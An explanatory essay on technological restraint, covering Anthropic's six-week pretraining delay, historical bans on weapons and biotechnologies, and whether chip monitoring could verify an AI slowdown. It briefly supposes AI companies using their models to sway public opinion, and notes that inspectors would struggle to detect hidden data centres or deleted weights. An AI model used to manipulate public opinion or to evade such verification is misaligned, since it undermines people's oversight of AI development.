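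In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* raised the possibility that the company's warnings were bluster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that it was better at finding them in practice.

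The restriction on this level of ability didn't last long. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had a model that raised similar worries by August at the latest, when, according to Berkowitz, it said it would slow development of Astra over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI therefore took four months or less to face the same decision. It also showed some restraint, which would be unexpected if rivals simply built whatever another company held back.

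Even a few months before rivals catch up can be useful if defenders have work to do. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within the first weeks of the programme. The model found flaws faster than people could repair them, but the repairs they made were still in place when rival models arrived.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Lotz reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "very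 substantial" in such a close race.

The AI Futures Project modelled the effect and got a much smaller number. Lifland reports that in the group's simulations the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The main assumption behind the figure is that Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed. Its staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing Claude models to help, so they know more when pretraining begins than they would have six weeks earlier. Their main loss is the help the new model would have given them during those weeks.

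A rough calculation, much simpler than the group's own model, shows how 42 days can shrink to two or three. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days costs 0.06 × 42, or about 2.5 days of progress. Several changes to the assumptions would alter the result:

- If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be 21 days.
- If Anthropic had stopped all its capabilities research as well, the loss would approach the full six weeks.
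- If the dangerous abilities can come only from a pretraining run of that size, better methods cannot make up the time, and the loss would again be close to six weeks.
- If another company would have reached those abilities first, Anthropic's delay would not postpone their arrival at all.

The last possibility is real, given how close the companies are. It would be less of a problem if a law imposed the same delay on everyone.

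The group's other results suggest that repeated waits slow progress more than a single late start. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. These waits interrupt the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, whereas the six-week delay affects only one model. But the longer estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

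Lifland's figure and Amodei's description are compatible, because a company that launches a product six weeks late can lose customers even if its research has barely slowed. If the delay sets Anthropic's technical progress back only a few days, rivals gain only a few days on it. That weakens the usual objection to acting alone, that a careful company loses its lead to a careless one, at least for limited pauses like this one.

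The estimate also leaves out the extra security work Anthropic does during the six weeks. Anyone who stole the finished weights would have an equivalent model at once, whatever the usual lag between companies or countries. If that work prevents such a theft, it could preserve months of lead, even though the pause itself delayed the technology by only a few days.

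## Which technologies were held back although people wanted them?

Restraint here means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that one could build and has reason to want. Some earlier cases lasted much longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. Governments have given up whole classes of weapons, and biologists have avoided certain experiments for decades. Such a case counts against the argument from demand only if somebody wanted the technology and somebody could have built it. How much it counts depends on what stopped them, how long they held back and whether anyone went ahead anyway.

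Restraint can be unilateral, where one party holds back alone, or coordinated, where an agreement or law also binds its rivals. The United States tried both with biological weapons, but neither stopped the Soviet Union from developing them.

### Biological weapons

Several great powers have wanted biological weapons. The Soviet Union began a programme in 1928, Japan spread plague among Chinese civilians during the Second World War, and the United States spent more than 25 years developing anthrax and other diseases as weapons. Many more countries could have built them, because they require trained microbiologists and fermentation tanks rather than enriched uranium.

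On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as immunisation. The heads of the armed forces had wanted to keep the weapons as an option. Nixon's civilian advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be very useful in battle, and that American nuclear weapons already deterred biological attacks. They also saw that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries against a superpower. The United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Because the country still had a much stronger deterrent, giving up biological weapons was a smaller sacrifice than it may appear.

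Countries coordinated their restraint through the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no independent inspection body to check whether they keep the promise (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

The Soviet Union signed the convention while it was starting the largest biological weapons programme in history. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to start the programme to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet scientists were to use new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses better suited to military use than natural strains. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on the weapons under civilian cover, according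 to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The breach lasted about two decades. Western governments learned its full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

Nixon's announcement had done little to reassure Moscow. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were still working on germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials knew this was false. The United States had also damaged its credibility in the late 1960s by running a covert disinformation campaign to make the Soviets believe it had a secret biological programme. Milton Leitenberg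 and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Soviet demand for biological weapons was real, but it came partly from a scientist looking for funds as well as from rivalry. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling further behind the West, and he probably concluded that the leadership would pay to catch up only if he promised weapons. He reportedly said that nobody would give scientists money for medicine, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't certain that the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. The army's General Staff still had to agree,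 and it was worried about both the United States and China.

The Soviet germ weapons programme is the best evidence among these cases for the argument from demand. If an American official had predicted in 1969 that the Soviets would build germ weapons whatever the United States did, the official would have been right. But that would have been a poor reason to continue the American programme, because continuing it would have added a second arsenal without removing the Soviet one. It might even have helped the Soviets, since one of their bomblets closely resembled an American model whose design the United States had declassified in the 1970s.

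Iraq, like the Soviet Union, developed biological weapons. It admitted in the 1990s that it had tested and stockpiled them, though investigators later concluded that it had abandoned the programme by 1996. Libya announced in 2003 that it would eliminate its own programme, but inspectors found no evidence that it had one. The US government now accuses North Korea and Russia of running offensive programmes. According to a State Department report quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Russia's programme "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Russia officially maintains that even the Soviet Union had no offensive programme. Most of the American evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check it, but Russia also keeps its military biology institutes closed to them.

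No country admits to having biological weapons today, unlike in 1969. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still arguing about how to verify compliance. After a session in August 2026, they had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

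### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970. He could imagine a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

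The gap between 25 and nine is a poor measure of how many bombs restraint prevented, because Kennedy was warning the public about a danger he hoped to prevent, and some of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb badly enough to build one. Abandoned programmes are better evidence, because a country that funds a weapons programme wants the weapon at least to some degree. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them.

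Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb for about two decades after the Second World War before dropping the idea in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which also protected them. Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. South Africa secretly built six bombs and had dismantled them by 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996, although Ukraine did not have independent control over the ones on its soil.

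Lack of skill explains only part of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, who then ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make them. The hardest step is usually obtaining enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large plants that inspectors and spy satellites have some chance of finding.

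The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits nearly every country without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other member has left the treaty to build one. Together with China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, and South Africa, these four bring the number of countries that have built nuclear weapons in the more than sixty years since Kennedy spoke to six.

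For the countries that already had bombs, the treaty did much less. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimated that the nine nuclear-armed countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is far below the Cold War peak of around 70,000, but the number available for military use has started to rise again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put that number at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. According to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people, including some world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons.

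Even the nuclear powers left some designs unbuilt. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the American hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. These are weaker examples of restraint than South Africa giving up its six bombs. Few people besides Teller may have wanted the 10-gigaton bomb, since a general with thousands of ordinary warheads has little use for one that could wreck a continent.

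### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were interested in lasers that could injure enemy soldiers' eyes from a distance. The US Army was developing one that fitted on a rifle. The Chinese state company Norinco offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs in 1995 and advertised that it could injure eyes up to about three kilometres away. Industrial countries already made lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, so many of them could have built such a weapon.

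The International Committee of the Red Cross and Sweden campaigned from the 1980s for a ban on blinding laser weapons. Doctors described the consequences of armies sending home large numbers of young people with incurable blindness, and Human Rights Watch published details of the American laser projects. The United States at first resisted a ban, then changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the following month. On 13 October 1995, diplomats in Vienna adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which countries are now discussing autonomous weapons. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and forbids selling or giving them to anyone.

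The ban has held for 31 years without a confirmed case of an army using such a weapon to blind people in battle. Norinco reportedly made only about two dozen ZM-87s before it stopped production. American officials suspected that North Korean troops had pointed a similar device at two US helicopters in 2003, but no one was injured.

Diplomats got this agreement partly by keeping it narrow. The protocol allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, lasers that destroy cameras and sensors, and accidental blinding during legitimate uses of lasers. By 2006, American troops in Iraq were shining green dazzling lasers at approaching drivers. Armies therefore kept most of what they wanted from lasers and gave up one use. A supporter of the argument from demand could reasonably answer that demand for blinding lasers was weak, since a soldier who can aim a laser at a person's eyes can usually aim a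 rifle at them instead, although Norinco evidently expected to find buyers.

### Human reproductive cloning

In 1996 scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In 2001 the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced a joint project to clone humans and said hundreds of couples had volunteered. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never presented a child or DNA evidence of cloning. Zavos said in 2009 that he had placed cloned embryos in four women and that none had given birth.

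Those patients were evidence of demand, even if the promoters exaggerated. They included infertile couples who wanted a genetically related child and parents who had lost a child. People still pay an American company about $50,000 to clone a pet.

Law was part of what stopped human cloning. Britain made it a crime in 2001, and a 1998 Council of Europe protocol forbids it in the countries that have ratified it. Dozens of other countries have their own bans. A proposed worldwide treaty failed because governments that wanted to forbid all cloning of human embryos could not agree with those that wanted to allow it for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although some states forbid it and the Food and Drug Administration says nobody may try it without its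 permission.

The technical obstacles make it hard to tell how much the laws achieved. The Edinburgh team made 277 attempts to produce Dolly. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same general method. They had put 79 embryos, cloned from the cells of a fetus, into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. With cells from adult monkeys, 181 embryos in 42 surrogates led to two live births, and both infants soon died. Anyone who tried this with humans would have to expect many miscarriages and some newborn deaths.

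A doctor could still have collected fees from desperate patients, and at least one tried. Yet nearly 30 years after Dolly, there is no confirmed human clone. Respectable scientists had little to gain, since success would probably have ended their careers, and the people willing to ignore their peers' disapproval were not very skilled at cloning. A secret birth is possible, since the Soviet example shows that secrets can last for decades. But a DNA test could easily prove that a child was a clone, and the promoters had strong reasons to publish one.

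### Heritable gene editing

Restraint on editing human embryos failed much sooner. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made it fairly easy to change an embryo's DNA, and the resulting person would pass the change on to any children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad agreement in society. Chinese guidelines had forbidden it since 2003.

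He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos anyway. In November 2018, just before the next summit, he revealed that a woman had given birth to twin girls from those embryos. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. He had tried to copy a natural CCR5 gene mutation that protects people from HIV, but did not reproduce it exactly, and some of the twins' cells may not have been edited at all.

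His recruits were couples in which the man had HIV. They clearly wanted children, but they didn't need gene editing to protect those children from infection, because clinics can already wash sperm. Many parents with inherited diseases also have an alternative, since doctors can test embryos and choose one without the faulty gene. The wider demand is probably for lower risks of common diseases or, among some customers, for taller and cleverer children. Scientists don't yet know how to provide either safely.

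By 2018 many laboratories had the equipment and skill to do what He Jiankui did. Several American scientists knew something of his plans beforehand, and some advised him against them, but none made them public. The prediction that someone would do it came true about three years after the Washington statement.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal law. A survey published in 2020 found that of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none clearly allowed it in general. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that involve it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but health officials called it premature and he did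 not go ahead. No further birth of an edited child was publicly known by the end of 2025.

Investors are now interested in heritable editing, and in 2025 at least three American start-ups were working towards it. The best funded, Preventive, announced $30 million in funding that October. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had looked at working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would do the safety research first and not rush into a pregnancy. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to prevent inherited disease. In May 2025 three professional and industry groups for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing.

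These companies could do much useful safety research without producing a child, so their existence doesn't mean restraint has failed again. But they make the eight years since He's announcement look more like a delay than a lasting refusal. One country's law is also less of an obstacle here than for a nuclear plant, because patients can travel and a fertility clinic is easy to set up.

### Mirror bacteria

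Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things mostly use one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite versions, and some biologists hoped eventually to assemble them into a living bacterium.

Scientists had respectable reasons for wanting to build mirror bacteria. Enzymes in the body break down mirror-image drugs slowly, so these drugs could last longer, and mirror bacteria might make them cheaply. Building one would also help scientists understand what a cell needs to live. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had a government grant to work towards mirror cells.

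In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Human and animal immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The group thought it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread uncontrollably through the environment. They recommended that nobody make one unless new evidence showed it to be safe, and Adamala had already dropped her own project.

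Mirror-life conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Scientists have found it harder to agree on how early to stop. Some would also hold back from building a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, because it would be a large step towards a whole bacterium. Others answer that mirror ribosomes could produce valuable drugs, and that a ban would give up these drugs to avoid a remote danger.

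Nobody is known to have defied the restraint on making mirror bacteria, but it is only two years old and rests mainly on voluntary agreement. The scientists who issued the warning thought that making one would take at least a decade and large investments, so there has been very little temptation so far. Still, scientists turned against a goal of their own before anybody had reached it. Doing so is easier at that stage than after companies and governments have come to depend on the result.

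### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with a thin haze of particles in the upper atmosphere. Volcanic eruptions can cool the planet in the same way. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

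Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1–10 trillion of harm from global warming a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Dozens of governments could afford that. But the benefits would be spread across the world, and no single company or country could collect payment for most of them. Korzekwa treats this as the main reason to doubt that his cases show people resisting a strong temptation. He also points out that geoengineering would work within months or years and that the damage from warming is still fairly low, so governments may see no need to start yet.

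Research is therefore a better test than deployment. For years climate scientists avoided studying solar geoengineering, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an influential article on it in 2006, and Korzekwa reports that the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Outdoor experiments remained very rare. Opponents said that nobody had shown the technique to be safe, but they also opposed experiments that could have helped test its safety.

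A Harvard team proposed the best-known experiment, SCoPEx. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would have released at most a couple of kilograms of particles, probably chalk dust, and measured how they behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden in June 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and several environmental groups objected that geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted them. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight in March 2021, and Harvard ended the project three years later.

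By then the American start-up Make Sunsets had gone ahead with less care. In 2022 its founder released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, and Mexico announced a ban in response. The company moved its launches to the United States. It sells "cooling credits" for about $10 per gram of sulphur dioxide. Its releases are millions of times too small to affect the climate measurably. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities.

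A more serious company, the American-Israeli Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. It says it would deploy them only if governments asked. Critics worry about a private company owning such a technology and keeping the details of its particle secret. In 2025, Britain's research agency ARIA put about £57 million into geoengineering research, including some small outdoor experiments under public supervision.

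Harvard's withdrawal does not seem to have caused either company's work, since Make Sunsets began before Harvard officially ended SCoPEx. Still, opponents stopped a project that had an independent advisory committee and planned to publish its results, but did not stop a start-up that had neither a committee nor such a plan. Blocking the experiment did not keep particles out of the sky, which is a problem for anyone who hoped it would. This doesn't quite show that the start-up replaced Harvard, because its balloons did not provide the measurements SCoPEx would have made.

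### Restraint that cost lives

Holding a technology back can also be a mistake. Korzekwa gives the example of human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. He thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers didn't run one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Ethics boards had made this kind of trial rare long before the pandemic. Demand was extremely strong, but a drug company that infected people without approval would have risked its whole business.

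Nuclear power has also been held back, and for longer. Italy closed its plants after the Chernobyl disaster, and Korzekwa estimates that safety rules in the United States made building a plant about ten times as expensive. He considers public support for those rules "gravely mistaken", and estimates that holding nuclear power back has sometimes meant losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. France built many reactors in the same decades, so only some countries held back, and the experience of those that didn't shows roughly what the others gave up.

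Biological weapons belong in two groups, because the ban failed in the Soviet Union and has largely held elsewhere.

| Outcome | Technology | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented so far | Human reproductive cloning | No confirmed birth since Dolly in 1996 |
| Prevented so far | Blinding lasers | No confirmed use in battle since the 1995 ban; dazzling lasers remain legal |
| Prevented so far | Mirror bacteria | Nobody can make one yet; the warning dates from December 2024 |
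| Delayed | Heritable gene editing | Three known children, born in China in 2018 and 2019; start-ups active since 2025 |
| Delayed | Solar geoengineering | Only tiny private releases since 2022; larger plans under development |
| Limited to a few actors | Nuclear weapons | Nine countries in 2026; South Africa gave up its bombs |
| Limited to a few actors | Biological weapons outside Russia | Iraq's programme ended; the United States accuses North Korea of having one |
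| Failed | Soviet biological weapons | About two decades of secret work in breach of the ban; the United States says Russia continues it |

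## What made restraint last, and does AI meet those conditions?

Two research projects have collected cases like these to find out why some restraint lasts, in the hope of learning something about AI. Matthijs Maas, who studied AI governance at the University of Cambridge, assembled the larger collection. He counted about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more investigation. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons would carry over to AGI, but he called those ratings subjective.

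Maas counts almost any long delay or abandoned project as restraint, whatever the cause. According to his essay for Verfassungsblog, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. The United States dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of their risks and costs. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would expect from self-interest alone and often better than people expected at the time.

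AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, looks for a narrower set of cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*: those in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern for harm to others. Nixon's decision on germ weapons hardly counts, since it mostly served American interests.

AI Impacts finds candidate cases by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then studies the promising ones. By October 2023 it had investigated only geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, names eleven other plausible cases, including airships and fracking. Even the figures for the three studied cases are rough. For example, the list estimates that challenge trials could have prevented between 100,000 and a million covid deaths.

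Korzekwa thinks social norms restrain people best when regulators can enforce them. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Restraint can also reinforce itself, as it did with nuclear power. Until about 1970, nuclear plants got cheaper as companies built more of them. Then regulation and protests cut the number of new plants, so builders learned less about making them cheap and safe, and the high costs made the next plant harder to justify.

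### Why nobody can compute a success rate

Anyone who counts such cases will miss some and wrongly include others. People remember the weapons that armies used, but a design that officials rejected at a meeting may be recorded only in a footnote. Maas adds that people who come across an abandoned project tend to assume it could never have worked. For both reasons, people underestimate how often restraint happens.

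The opposite mistake is to credit restraint when a project failed for ordinary reasons. Maas's essay says that electric cars once sold as well as petrol cars in the United States, but declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One reader objected that batteries were a much likelier reason, since until recently they stored too little energy to compete. Another replied that the explanations overlap, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because of their short range. Electric cars came back once batteries had improved, which supports the first reader's explanation. If batteries were the main problem, electric cars lost to a better technology, and their decline is not evidence about restraint.

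Suppose 60 of Maas's 160 candidates turn out to be like this, and 100 are genuine. To calculate a success rate, a researcher would also need to know how many dangerous technologies people wanted and could have built, and nobody has that number. If it is 200, restraint worked half the time, and if it is 2,000, only 5% of the time. Researchers also chose these cases because somebody held back, so failed attempts at restraint, such as the Soviet breach of the germ weapons ban, are easy to leave out. A few solid cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can, but even 160 wouldn't be enough to estimate how likely restraint is for AI.

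### Seven conditions

The cases are more useful as evidence of what helped. Seven conditions recur in them and in recent proposals for AI treaties.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was missing or not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Nuclear weapons need rare materials | Many laboratories could edit embryos |
| Visible inputs | Enrichment plants are large and hard to hide | Soviet germ weapons laboratories had civilian cover |
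| Verifiable compliance | Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites | The germ weapons convention has no inspectors |
| Acceptable substitutes | Armies gave up blinding lasers but kept dazzling ones | Police had no equally good way to identify a stranger from a photo |
| Weak military or commercial advantage | No country can collect payment for cooling the planet | Nuclear powers kept their bombs |
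| A clear moral norm | Cloning a human would end a scientist's career | He Jiankui edited embryos anyway |
| Early action | Biologists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make one | Five countries had tested nuclear bombs before the treaty |

Several of these conditions usually occurred together, and there are too few cases to say which mattered most. Frontier AI meets some of them much better than others.

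### Chips are easier to watch than algorithms

Of the conditions that made restraint last, AI best meets the need for visible inputs. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that only a handful of suppliers make the machines and memory that such chips require. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

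Barnett's proposed regime would therefore ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors from rival countries would check that everyone complied.

Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors would struggle to detect a secret data centre, and recommends tracking the chips. Korzekwa notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while even a known data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

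Algorithmic progress is a more serious difficulty, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the low rate an equally capable model would take about 410 chips after five years. At the high rate, it would take about 28 after two years. If a treaty limited only the size of training runs, the limit would therefore have to keep falling, until inspectors had to look for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office.

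For this reason Barnett would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Fairly few people can advance the frontier today, so inspectors could interview them regularly and might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. This safeguard would be much weaker once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Restraint also gets harder after someone has trained a dangerous model. The model can run on a few chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete its copies but could not reliably prove to a rival that none remain. By contrast, South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium.

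### What people would have to give up

A ban is easier to accept if people keep most of what they want, as armies did with lasers. Barnett's regime would let people keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want something milder. If AI research automated by AI became too risky, they would have companies move staff and chips from its riskiest parts into safety research and useful applications, such as tools for biology. They argue this needn't slow innovation overall.

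Customers might accept that bargain, but investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Maas found that countries and companies gave up technologies more readily when the work took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and the intermediate steps weren't profitable. Mirror bacteria fit that description, but AI companies can sell nearly every intermediate model. TSMC, which makes chips for AI and many other purposes, already has $165 billion in annual revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

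Dependence on AI also makes restraint politically harder. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove one company's models, even with substitutes available. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models to influence public opinion. AI's military advantage is harder to measure than its revenue, but governments expect one, and that is enough to make them reluctant to stop.

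A norm against building dangerous AI has some support inside the industry. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees, from every frontier AI company in the United States, signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. But the signatories asked for the option of slowing down, a much weaker demand than the biologists' recommendation that nobody make a mirror bacterium. Korzekwa doubts that scientists could make AI research taboo as they once did with geoengineering, because so many people have already built careers on it. He thinks the public would support concrete limits on AI, but lawmakers would struggle to define what they were banning.

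Restraint may also have to succeed more often with AI than it did in the earlier cases. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and the world has survived so far. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, as Korzekwa thinks possible, restraint that worked only as well as it has for nuclear weapons would not be enough.

### Could the United States and China verify a slowdown?

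There is a reasonable technical case that a verified slowdown is workable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology. Some agreements could be verified with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If a rival didn't trust the monitoring equipment, governments could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though this would stop everything those chips were doing.

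Sceptics doubt that there is time to build such a system, or that China would join. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that earlier inspection systems took decades to build. He thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American lead. Barnett agrees that leaders would probably refuse intrusive inspections today, but thinks they might accept them if they saw the alternative as a race to catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether, and how soon, governments will become frightened enough to accept inspections.

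Even a pause that both countries wanted might not last, according to a model by the economist Li Gan in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The trailing country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because at first it gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it gets less from them as the gap closes. Both countries pause their research but keep installing chips, so a country that cheats later in the pause has more computing power and advances faster. After two years, the trailing country could reach the level where the leader stopped in 5.7 months.

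The less time countries have to respond to cheating, the more monitoring they need to deter it. Cooperation breaks down when the cost of that monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour a plan with a five-year pause, much longer than the agreement could last in any of these cases.

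Gan's illustrative figures depend on assumed national payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, though both countries would give up more. The example still shows that a pause can become harder to maintain even if nobody cheats.

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a pause. In late September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November on the White House's timetable (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to a headline in The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with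 China on AI safety*, 2026).

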